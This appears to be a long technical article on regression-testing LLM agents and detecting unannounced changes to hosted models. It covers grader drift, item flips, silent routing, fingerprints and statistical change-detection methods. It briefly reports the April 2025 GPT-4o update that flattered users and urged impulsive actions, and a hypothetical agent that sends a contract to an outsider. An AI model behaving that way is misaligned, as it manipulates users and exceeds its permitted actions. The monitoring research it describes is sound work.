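A regression suite needs tasks that stay the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small frozen set of tests that covers the core workflows and the failures a team has already seen. The team runs it whenever the provider or model version, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or a large part of the document collection changes. The checks look for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaked private data, and allow the wording to vary.

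The team should also restore the same files, accounts and tool versions before each run, so that the test environment stays as fixed as the tasks. It helps to alternate runs of the old and new versions over the same hours. If the team instead compares this week's score with one saved last month, a slower server or a changed website will look like a change in the agent.

Microsoft recommends adding harder cases to a regression suite once the same prompts pass repeatedly, because a test that always passes no longer covers meaningful risk. The added cases should be scored separately, since the new mix of tasks would otherwise shift the average even if the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. Old cases that always pass are still worth running if they test for serious misbehaviour.

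A test that checks only the final answer can miss the most important part of an agent's behaviour. An email assistant may correctly report that it has sorted the inbox, but it may also have sent a contract to an outsider. A test suite for agents therefore also examines the record of which tools the agent called, with which arguments, in what order and with what effect on the outside system. Ordinary code can do much of this without a model to interpret the text, for example by comparing the recipient of each sent email with a list of permitted addresses.

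Checking individual steps can also reduce the number of runs a test needs. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a system that represents a workflow as a graph of steps and scores each one. In simulations of six kinds of model update, covering 18 combinations of scenario and workflow, the system detected 94 percent of the regressions, and 88 percent of its alarms were correct. Tests of the final result alone needed four times as many cases to reach the same statistical power.

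Results were less clear-cut in a pilot with real changes, where eight of 23 alarms were genuine, twelve were borderline and three were false. One useful alarm came after the prompt for a customer-service agent was rewritten. The agent had begun passing worse arguments to the account-lookup step, which affected the later steps, and the team reversed the change within hours.

It is also possible to compare whole sequences of actions without deciding in advance which step matters. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, use a similarity score $k$ between two sequences and a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

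$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(\tau,\tau')]+E[k(\sigma,\sigma')]-2E[k(\tau,\sigma)]$$

Here $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are two runs under the original condition, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are two runs under the new one, and $E$ stands for the average. If runs from different conditions are as alike as runs from the same condition, the result is zero apart from noise. One version of $k$ compares how often the agent uses each tool, and another compares the order of its calls. Raj and colleagues developed the method to compare an agent's behaviour on original and reworded tasks, and found it much more sensitive than success rates. It would work equally well for comparing two model versions. But a detected change only means that the agent does the task differently, and the new way may be better.

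Bhardwaj's results show that this kind of sensitivity is easy to misread. He reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of a few numbers, such as its length and tool use, and reports that this method had 86 percent detection power where pass-or-fail tests had none. But every run in that experiment passed, so the pass-or-fail tests had no drop to detect. He also had not yet deliberately introduced any regressions, so the 86 percent doesn't show how often the method would detect a harmful change.

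### Pass, fail or undecided

When the evidence is too weak for a decision, a test suite should report that instead of forcing a pass or a fail. Bhardwaj's rule returns "fail" if a drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It returns "pass" if there is no significant drop and the test had enough runs to detect one that mattered. Everything else is "inconclusive", including the 70 and 62 percent in the opening example. If an agent is required to pass 85 percent of its runs and keeps passing 90 percent, the verdict is still inconclusive after 100 runs but is a pass after 200.

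A real drop can still pass under this rule, because a test with 80 percent power misses one in five such drops. A stricter approach requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within a range the team considers harmless.

Suites with many tests need a further correction. With 50 independent tests at the 5 percent level, an unchanged agent has a 92 percent chance of failing at least one. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Bhardwaj uses, keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of alarms that are false at 5 percent. Either correction makes a real drop on any one task harder to detect.

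### Items that flip while the average holds

An update can break some tasks and repair others, leaving the average score almost unchanged. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, were early to treat this as a testing problem. They had five OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation label comments as toxic or harmless, using four prompts. Across the possible updates from one model to another, 10.9 percent of predictions went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy improved, the new model nearly always mislabelled at least one comment that the old model had labelled correctly.

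Some of those flips must have been noise, but probably not most. Ma and colleagues also ran the models 20 times on each input at a higher temperature, and 63.8 percent of the flips were on inputs where the model gave the same answer all 20 times.

Researchers who studied model updates concluded that a regression suite should group similar cases into slices and set a limit for each slice, rather than fail whenever one item flips or rely on the overall average. In their data on software discussions, 90 percent of the flips from right to wrong were in toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5 percent of the set. They also recommend recording the prompt version, since results from one prompt may not hold for another. On general web comments, one update lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but raised it by 4.1 points with a prompt that included examples.

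*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides the best measurement of flips in recent models. Xu and Wu put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, to test graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction-following. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on the instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3 percent of its questions became reliably worse and 11.3 percent reliably better. In all nine comparisons, some questions became reliably better and others reliably worse. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, at least 95 percent of the shuffles produced no false changes.

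They also checked what a single run of each question would have shown. Across the nine comparisons, 175 questions went from right to wrong in the single runs. Only 87 of those were reliable regressions, and the single runs missed 115 others. Comparing one run before an update with one run after can therefore suggest which cases to rerun, but it doesn't reliably show what broke.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, under the same model name. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change to its infrastructure. Random variation would explain the result just as well, and telling the two apart would have required repeated runs on both days.

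The definition of success matters too. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points when Xu and Wu required exact formatting, but by only 0.04 when they tolerated small deviations. For a program that has to parse the output this was a real regression, while a human reader might never notice. (Xu and Wu tested the models one after another, so a change in OpenAI's servers during those two weeks could also have contributed to the differences.)

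### When the grader changes

Many suites use a language model to grade answers that code can't check. The grader's behaviour can change for the same reasons as the agent's. Teams can limit this by pinning the grader (fixing its snapshot, prompt and settings). If the grader's weights are downloadable, the team can keep a copy of them. A hosted grader may still change while its name stays the same, and providers eventually retire old snapshots.

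The simplest control is to save the agent's old outputs and grade them again. If last month's answers now get lower marks, either the grader or its instructions have changed, or the grader's marks vary a lot at random. Human ratings of the same answers can show which version of the grader agrees better with people.

Li turned this into a continuous test. He kept a frozen set of 200 answers with human ratings and had the current grader rescore one of them after every fifth new item. The answers and ratings never changed, so a lasting shift in the gap between human and automatic scores had to come from the grader. He used one e-process to monitor this gap and another to monitor the product's own scores. If both raised an alarm close together, the system attributed the change to the grader.

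Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The test detected this in all 60 runs on one set of assistant answers, typically about 500 items after the change, and in 50 of 60 runs on a set of summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the product monitor checked only for falling scores. A stricter grading prompt was a harder case because it made the product seem worse. On the assistant answers, the test correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in ten.

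The method worked only with enough frozen answers. In a test with simulated changes to the grader, Li used 50 frozen answers and scored one after every 20 new items. The product alarm usually went off long before the grader alarm, and the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The version with more frozen answers cost about 64 percent as much as having the expensive grader score every item.

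Replacing the grader can change which outputs rank highest, as well as the average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored the proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote specific comments on each proposal, but it gave 93 percent of them a single score, which hardly distinguished good proposals from bad. As a result, 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed.

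Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 gradings before a new grader takes over. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, a correction is enough. If the ranking of the items has changed, the team has to regrade the old outputs. A grader that no longer separates good outputs from bad ones shouldn't be used. The audit has to use the kind of material the team works with, because the same Mistral version could still tell good from bad in code reviews.

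A grader can also become less reliable while its model stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for a loss of agreement with human raters, which can happen because new kinds of cases arrive. Grading the same frozen answers again can't reveal this, so people also have to rate a sample of recent answers.

A grader's results also depend on how much of each report it reads. To save money, Ren and Ahn at first gave their grader only the beginning and end of long reports, about 6 percent of the text. About 90 percent of the reports seemed free of contradictions. When the grader read 20 reports in full, it found contradictions in all but one.

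### What suites miss

Small drops go undetected because few teams can afford the thousands of runs needed to detect them. Anthropic missed a drop of about 3 percent before a release in 2026, and the table above shows why a drop that small is easy to miss. It can still matter to a company with millions of users, because some of them will encounter it every day.

More runs don't help if the suite never reaches the state in which the fault occurs. One Claude Code bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. A suite that starts each task in a fresh session and finishes in ten minutes would never have caught it. A team can find such faults by deliberately testing unusual states, for example by resuming old sessions, filling the context until the harness compacts it, or making a tool fail halfway through.

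Long sessions are expensive to repeat, and studies of regression testing have largely left them out. Xu and Wu asked single questions. Bhardwaj's runs produced about 100 to 560 tokens on average, and he says he didn't test agents that take hundreds of steps. Yet failures accumulate in long sessions. In Ren and Ahn's data, 16.7 percent of sessions with five or more turns contained a failure, compared with 3.4 percent of one-turn sessions.

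The build under test may also differ from the one users have. Engineers may test an internal version, or call the model through the API without the product's system prompt, memory and context management. Their tests can then correctly show no change in the model while the product gets worse.

Testing on live traffic avoids this mismatch, but it is less sensitive. Ren and Ahn added artificial faults to the logs of half their users to find out what their test could catch. For the test to detect a rise in failed answers 80 percent of the time, the rate had to increase by 3.2 percentage points, nearly doubling from its normal 3.6 percent. The rate of users having to repeat a request had to increase by 18.1 points.

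## What changes behind an unchanged model name?

A customer's software uses a model name to direct its requests, but the name doesn't determine which system answers. The provider can change the weights, instructions, safety filters and machines without changing the name. In September and October 2026, one researcher questioned five chatbot configurations every day for a month. Four of them began answering differently, either for several days or permanently, and their interfaces showed little or no sign of the change.

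### The layers under one name

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) treats a hosted model as a stack of parts that the provider assembles for each request. The weights are the most obvious part. Retraining them can affect any answer, and customers can return to the old snapshot only if the provider still offers it.

System prompts are quicker to change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that these models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt in its own app. The fix would not have reached developers who use the API.

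Safety filters are often classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable has more filters. On cybersecurity tests, Fable performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8 because its filters redirect those requests to Opus. Filters can also differ by seller. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, an August 2026 update to the biology filter reached Anthropic's own apps and platform first and was due to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds later.

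Providers can also change the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in 2026. They can also reduce numerical precision through quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits and makes the model cheaper to run. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If those values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, weights of 0.29 and 0.34 both become 0.33. Quantisation affects every request because it changes the weights themselves, whereas rounding errors caused by server load vary from request to request. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that another company may host a quantised copy of a model under the original's name.

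Hardware and routing can also change. Routing decides which servers handle a request, and sometimes which model. Providers also test changes on some users first, so two customers can reach different systems under the same model name at the same time.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this problem widely known. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked the models to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 said nearly all of them were not, so it did about as well as random guessing. It also left out the step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to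 four.

The first version of the paper tested only primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* by testing 500 composite numbers, and the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime. They concluded that neither version could really do the task, and that OpenAI had only changed which answer the model guessed.

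The 84 percent in the revised paper suggests that the March version did more than guess. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and nearly all of those have a small factor. The March version could apparently recognise composites with a small factor but not those without one.

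The more lasting point in Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is that capability differs from behaviour. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. They argue that models get their capabilities from pretraining, which takes months and which companies don't repeat for the same model. Companies regularly fine-tune models after pretraining, which is cheaper and mostly changes behaviour. A lower score on the same prompt therefore doesn't show that the model has lost an ability. If a reworded prompt restores the old score, the model still has the ability. If several rewordings fail, the model may have lost it, or nobody may have found the right wording yet.

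The two can be equally bad for users. In the original study, code from the newer version of GPT-4 failed partly because the model had started adding text around it, which breaks any program that runs the output directly. An agent's harness keeps sending prompts written for the old behaviour until someone rewrites them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one weight update in unusual detail. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

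Somebody who talked to "GPT-4o" throughout that week got the old weights, then the new weights, then the new weights with different instructions, and finally the old weights again. A researcher who compared Friday's answers with Monday's could have mistaken the effect of the changed system prompt for another retraining.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's stored memories of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, so a model with the same weights could behave differently for different people.

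OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, all under the same name.

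### When another model answers

In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that the model they had chosen wasn't always the one replying. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had first presented such routing as a safeguard for "acute distress". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users couldn't turn it off, and many of those who complained were paying customers.

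Silent routing makes it easy to mistake a switch to another model for a change in the original one. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a user reported that GPT-4o had become worse. A reply quoted OpenAI's explanation of a "Used GPT-5" note that by then appeared under some rerouted messages. GPT-4o's weights may not have changed, although the thread doesn't establish that routing caused the complaint.

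A similar case involved OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers rerouted requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of the command-line program notified users of the switch. OpenAI acknowledged that the system sometimes flagged harmless work. On February 12, one subscriber felt that Codex had become slower and different during the day, so he turned on its logs. The field that names the responding model showed a GPT-5.2 snapshot. His post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), is only one person's report, but it fits OpenAI's description.

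That check would not have exposed a safeguard that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable would still answer requests for help with developing frontier language models, but less effectively and without telling users. The methods included changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (which shift the model's internal activity as it writes) and applying a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. A regression suite with no tasks on that topic would not have triggered the safeguard.

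Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers called the policy "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic reversed it a day after the release. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had originally chosen an invisible safeguard because it could have a narrower target and be ready sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard, the company explained, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a provider could use the same methods on one political group or one person, and that outsiders would find it very hard to notice, but gives no example of a provider doing so.

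By late 2026, Anthropic's apps displayed a notice when a flagged Fable request went to an Opus model, and labelled the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The filters that flag requests check everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and search results, so an agent could open a file about malware and do the rest of its work on a different model. The agent is then running on different weights, but the file caused the switch. If the operator removed the file and replayed the task on Fable, the switch should not happen.

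The default is more explicit for developers. Anthropic's API stops and gives a reason unless the developer has set up a fallback. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says flagged API requests can return an error. It also says the model behind an alias (a general name that points to a specific model) can change and can depend on what access OpenAI has approved for the customer. So two companies could use the same alias and reach different models.

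### A month of daily questions

Most of these accounts come from providers and annoyed users. Vasilyev's *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) instead measured random variation, differences between days and changes of service in a single experiment. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, he used ordinary chat apps to test five configurations: Mistral's Vibe in Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at both high and maximum effort.

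Each configuration rated the long-term effect of 40 actions by recent US administrations on a scale from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from 1 to 5. It also gave its confidence and a short comment for each item. Vasilyev ran every prompt twice in a row each day, in fresh temporary chats. Both runs listed the items in the same order, which changed every day. Vasilyev collected 16,500 judgements over the month.

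The table gives the average difference between two scores for the same action.

| What differed | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same prompt, run twice in a row | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| The day, and the order of the items | a further 0.08 to 0.20 |
| 25 days between runs instead of one (without Mistral) | a further 0.06 to 0.14 |
| High or maximum effort in Opus 5, same day | 0.38 in total |
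| Any other two configurations, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 in total |

Vasilyev thinks the new order caused most of the jump between consecutive days. One more day of news could hardly change a judgement of policies from months or years earlier, and the jump appeared in every configuration. The jump depended little on how far an item had moved in the list, so the cause seems to be the changed prompt as a whole. This is plausible, but the order and the day always changed together, and runs a day apart could also have reached different servers or settings. A third daily run that repeated the previous day's order would have separated the two explanations.

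Opus 5's scores at maximum and high effort differed about as much as its scores in repeated runs at the same setting. If Anthropic had silently lowered the effort from maximum to high, the change would have been hard to detect from these scores. A long coding job might reveal a larger difference, because the agent can use the extra effort to check its work.

A daily average over all items and both runs largely cancels out random differences on single items, so Vasilyev could find three lasting changes.

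**Sonnet 5.** Vasilyev asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Sonnet usually answered January 2026, but on six days between September 18 and 24 it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were 16 percent longer, it rated the reforms as less effective and less contested, and it gave actions a score of zero about twice as often. He compared these six days with every other possible set of six from the 29 days with a clear answer. Fewer than one set in 10,000 showed as large a difference in comment length.

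That test treats the days as interchangeable, although neighbouring days may resemble each other for unrelated reasons. The data from September 22, in the middle of the episode, are more convincing. Sonnet again reported a January cutoff that day, and both comment length and contestedness returned to their usual levels, then moved away from them again the next day. Vasilyev infers that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. The new Sonnet 5.5 can't be the explanation, because it reported a June cutoff. But a different system prompt could have changed both the reported date and the style, so the evidence doesn't show whether the model itself changed or only its configuration.

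On September 27, Mistral renamed its app's incognito mode "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral was moving the account to a new version of its product. The average comment on an action grew from 31 characters to 90, and confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. The average absolute action score fell from 3.20 to 2.50. The new system was also more consistent, with the difference between same-day runs falling from 0.66 to 0.46. The 0.55 in the table is therefore an average over two systems.

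This change has the clearest cause, because the answers shifted on the day of the migration and stayed at the new level. But the migration may have replaced the model, its instructions and its tools together, and the new version doesn't show which model it uses. Mistral moved individual and team accounts first and gave large organisations six months to follow, so customers of the same product could be using different systems for much of that time.

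On five of the seven days from September 15 to 21, Opus 5 was much more neutral at both effort settings. The share of actions it scored as zero rose from 0.3 to 8.0 percent at high effort, and from 2.5 to 14.3 percent at maximum. Comments with words such as "uncertain" or "contested" became twice as common. The shift ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5.

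Vasilyev had picked out the five odd days after seeing the data, which makes almost any difference look significant. He therefore also compared all nine days before the release with all the days after it, and eleven of twelve measures still differed at the 5 percent level. The two effort settings rose and fell together, so the cause was probably something they shared. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 didn't change during the month, but it doesn't cover every kind of chat, and Vasilyev doesn't know what happened. Opus's comments stayed the same length, and it gave the same knowledge cutoff throughout, so asking for the cutoff, which had revealed Sonnet's change, would not have revealed this one.

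Vasilyev cites similar findings from a 2025 study by Cen and colleagues, who queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They found both gradual drift and sudden changes, and only some of the sudden changes coincided with known updates.

### A fingerprint that keeps changing

A provider could make such changes visible by attaching a version number to each answer. OpenAI's API comes close to this with a field called `system_fingerprint`, which OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration that served the request. OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed.

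Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names from a single account, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. Four of the names referred to dated snapshots.

| Model name | Share of the most common value | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
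| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The chance that two requests drawn at random from this collection have the same value can't exceed the share of the most common value:

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \leq p_{\max}\sum_i p_i = p_{\max}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of value $i$. Even for the most stable name, two random requests would have different values at least 81 percent of the time. For `gpt-4.1` the figure is at least 93 percent. An operator who compared one request from before an incident with one from after would nearly always find a "change".

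The values carry some information. The general name `gpt-4o` shared 121 values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's statement that the name pointed to the August version. But OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the field covers. A new value could mean new weights, or that the request reached another group of servers with the same weights and slightly different software. An unchanged value doesn't guarantee that nothing changed, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a new safety filter would alter the value. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't include it.

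OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* page says that snapshots let developers lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Ristea and Mavroudis show that the serving configuration behind a dated snapshot varies constantly. They analysed the fingerprints that identify the configuration, not the model's answers, so their data can't show whether behaviour varied too.

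## How can an outsider detect that a hosted model has changed?

An outsider can send the same short prompts repeatedly and compare the new answers with saved ones. Researchers who did this every hour for more than four months found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, and the cheapest version of the method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. But a detected change doesn't show which part of the service changed, or whether an agent that uses it now performs worse.

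Simpler checks don't work well. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field changes too often to be useful, and models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several open-weight models could identify themselves. They could name their family and developer, but correctly answered fewer than 5 percent of direct questions about their size or numerical precision. When a system prompt said that the model was Llama, other models usually identified themselves as Llama.

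### Two samples of one token

Suppose a prompt asks a model to choose A or B. A customer sends it 100 times as a baseline and gets "A" 50 times, then sends it 100 times today and gets "A" 75 times. A two-sample test asks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. If they did, the best estimate of the shared rate is 125 out of 200, or 0.625, and the difference in standard errors is:

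$$z = \frac{0.75-0.50}{\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375 \times \left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 3.65$$

An unchanged model would produce a gap this large about once in 3,800 comparisons.

The arithmetic is the same as for pass rates, but each observation requires one token instead of a whole agent run. The prompt can also be about anything, because it doesn't matter whether "A" is a good answer. Small shifts still take many calls to detect, about 1,560 on each side to tell 50 percent from 55 percent with 80 percent power, so the methods below try to get more information from each call.

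All of these detection methods need a baseline from the model before it changed. With an open-weight model, the customer can create one afterwards by running the published weights, although differences in serving software may look like a model change. With a closed model, a customer who starts monitoring after an incident can no longer collect a baseline.

### Model Equality Testing

Longer answers contain more information, but two 50-token answers hardly ever match exactly, so counting identical answers doesn't work. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They use this count as the similarity score in maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that Raj and colleagues applied to sequences of tool calls. With this score, the discrepancy for one prompt simplifies to:

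$$\text{MMD}^2 = \sum_i \sum_v \left(p_i(v)-q_i(v)\right)^2$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the share of baseline answers with token $v$ at position $i$, and $q_i(v)$ is the corresponding share today. In the A-or-B example, the result is $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$. The test compares each position separately, so it can't detect a change in which tokens occur together if each token's share at each position stays the same.

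A permutation test then shows how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce. The customer shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the discrepancy each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed.

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers per snippet. The method needs only text output. With five open-weight models, its median power (the chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4 percent against quantised or watermarked versions, where a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit weights. More than half the time, it also detected 42 steps of fine-tuning on code, although the prompts had nothing to do with code, so test prompts don't have to resemble the customer's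 own work.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and no provider saw the results before publication.)

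The method did worse in later tests by Cai and colleagues, where its statistical power stayed below 20 percent on smaller models quantised to 8 bits.

### Log-probability tracking

A sampled token shows only which answer the model drew. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. In the A-or-B example, the value for "A" would move from −0.69 to −0.29. One call before the change and one after would be enough to detect this if identical requests always returned the same values. In practice the values vary, so the customer still has to average several calls.

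Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Their statistic is the average change across all the tokens that the API lists:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)}-\bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of different tokens. APIs list only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so if a token is missing from a response, the method gives it the lowest value in that response. The method again uses a permutation test to compute the p-value.

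One study compared detection methods on 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, made by fine-tuning the models, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

| Method | AUC | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
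|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The first two methods' margins of error overlap, so the clear advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower price. Tracking log probabilities could reveal a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Changes made with LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that alters the model much less, were hard to detect with all three methods.

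### Thirty-seven suspected changes

At that price, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. Testing after each response at the usual 5 percent level would have raised about 85,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed, so they set a far stricter rule. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses from an endpoint with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. A value of 1.0 means that the typical listed token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely.

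They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
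| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. This seems to be only partly because most of the endpoints served such models. OpenAI and xAI, which mainly sell their own closed models, had one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years, or about 0.1 per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the other eight providers. A model's published weights are fixed, but each host chooses the precision, the software and the prompt format, and can even substitute another model.

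Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, because there is no public record to check them against. The researchers had asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Because its rule was strict, the survey must also have missed smaller changes. It would have missed slow drift too, since neighbouring days would always look alike. The zero for OpenAI therefore rules out only sudden, large changes in the first token after "x". OpenAI could still have made frequent small changes to its servers.

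### Prompts on the edge between two answers

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary text output and is nearly as sensitive as methods that use log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied.

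The softmax formula explains why ties are so sensitive. If A and B are the only candidates and A's score is higher by $\Delta$, the probability of A at temperature $T$ is:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

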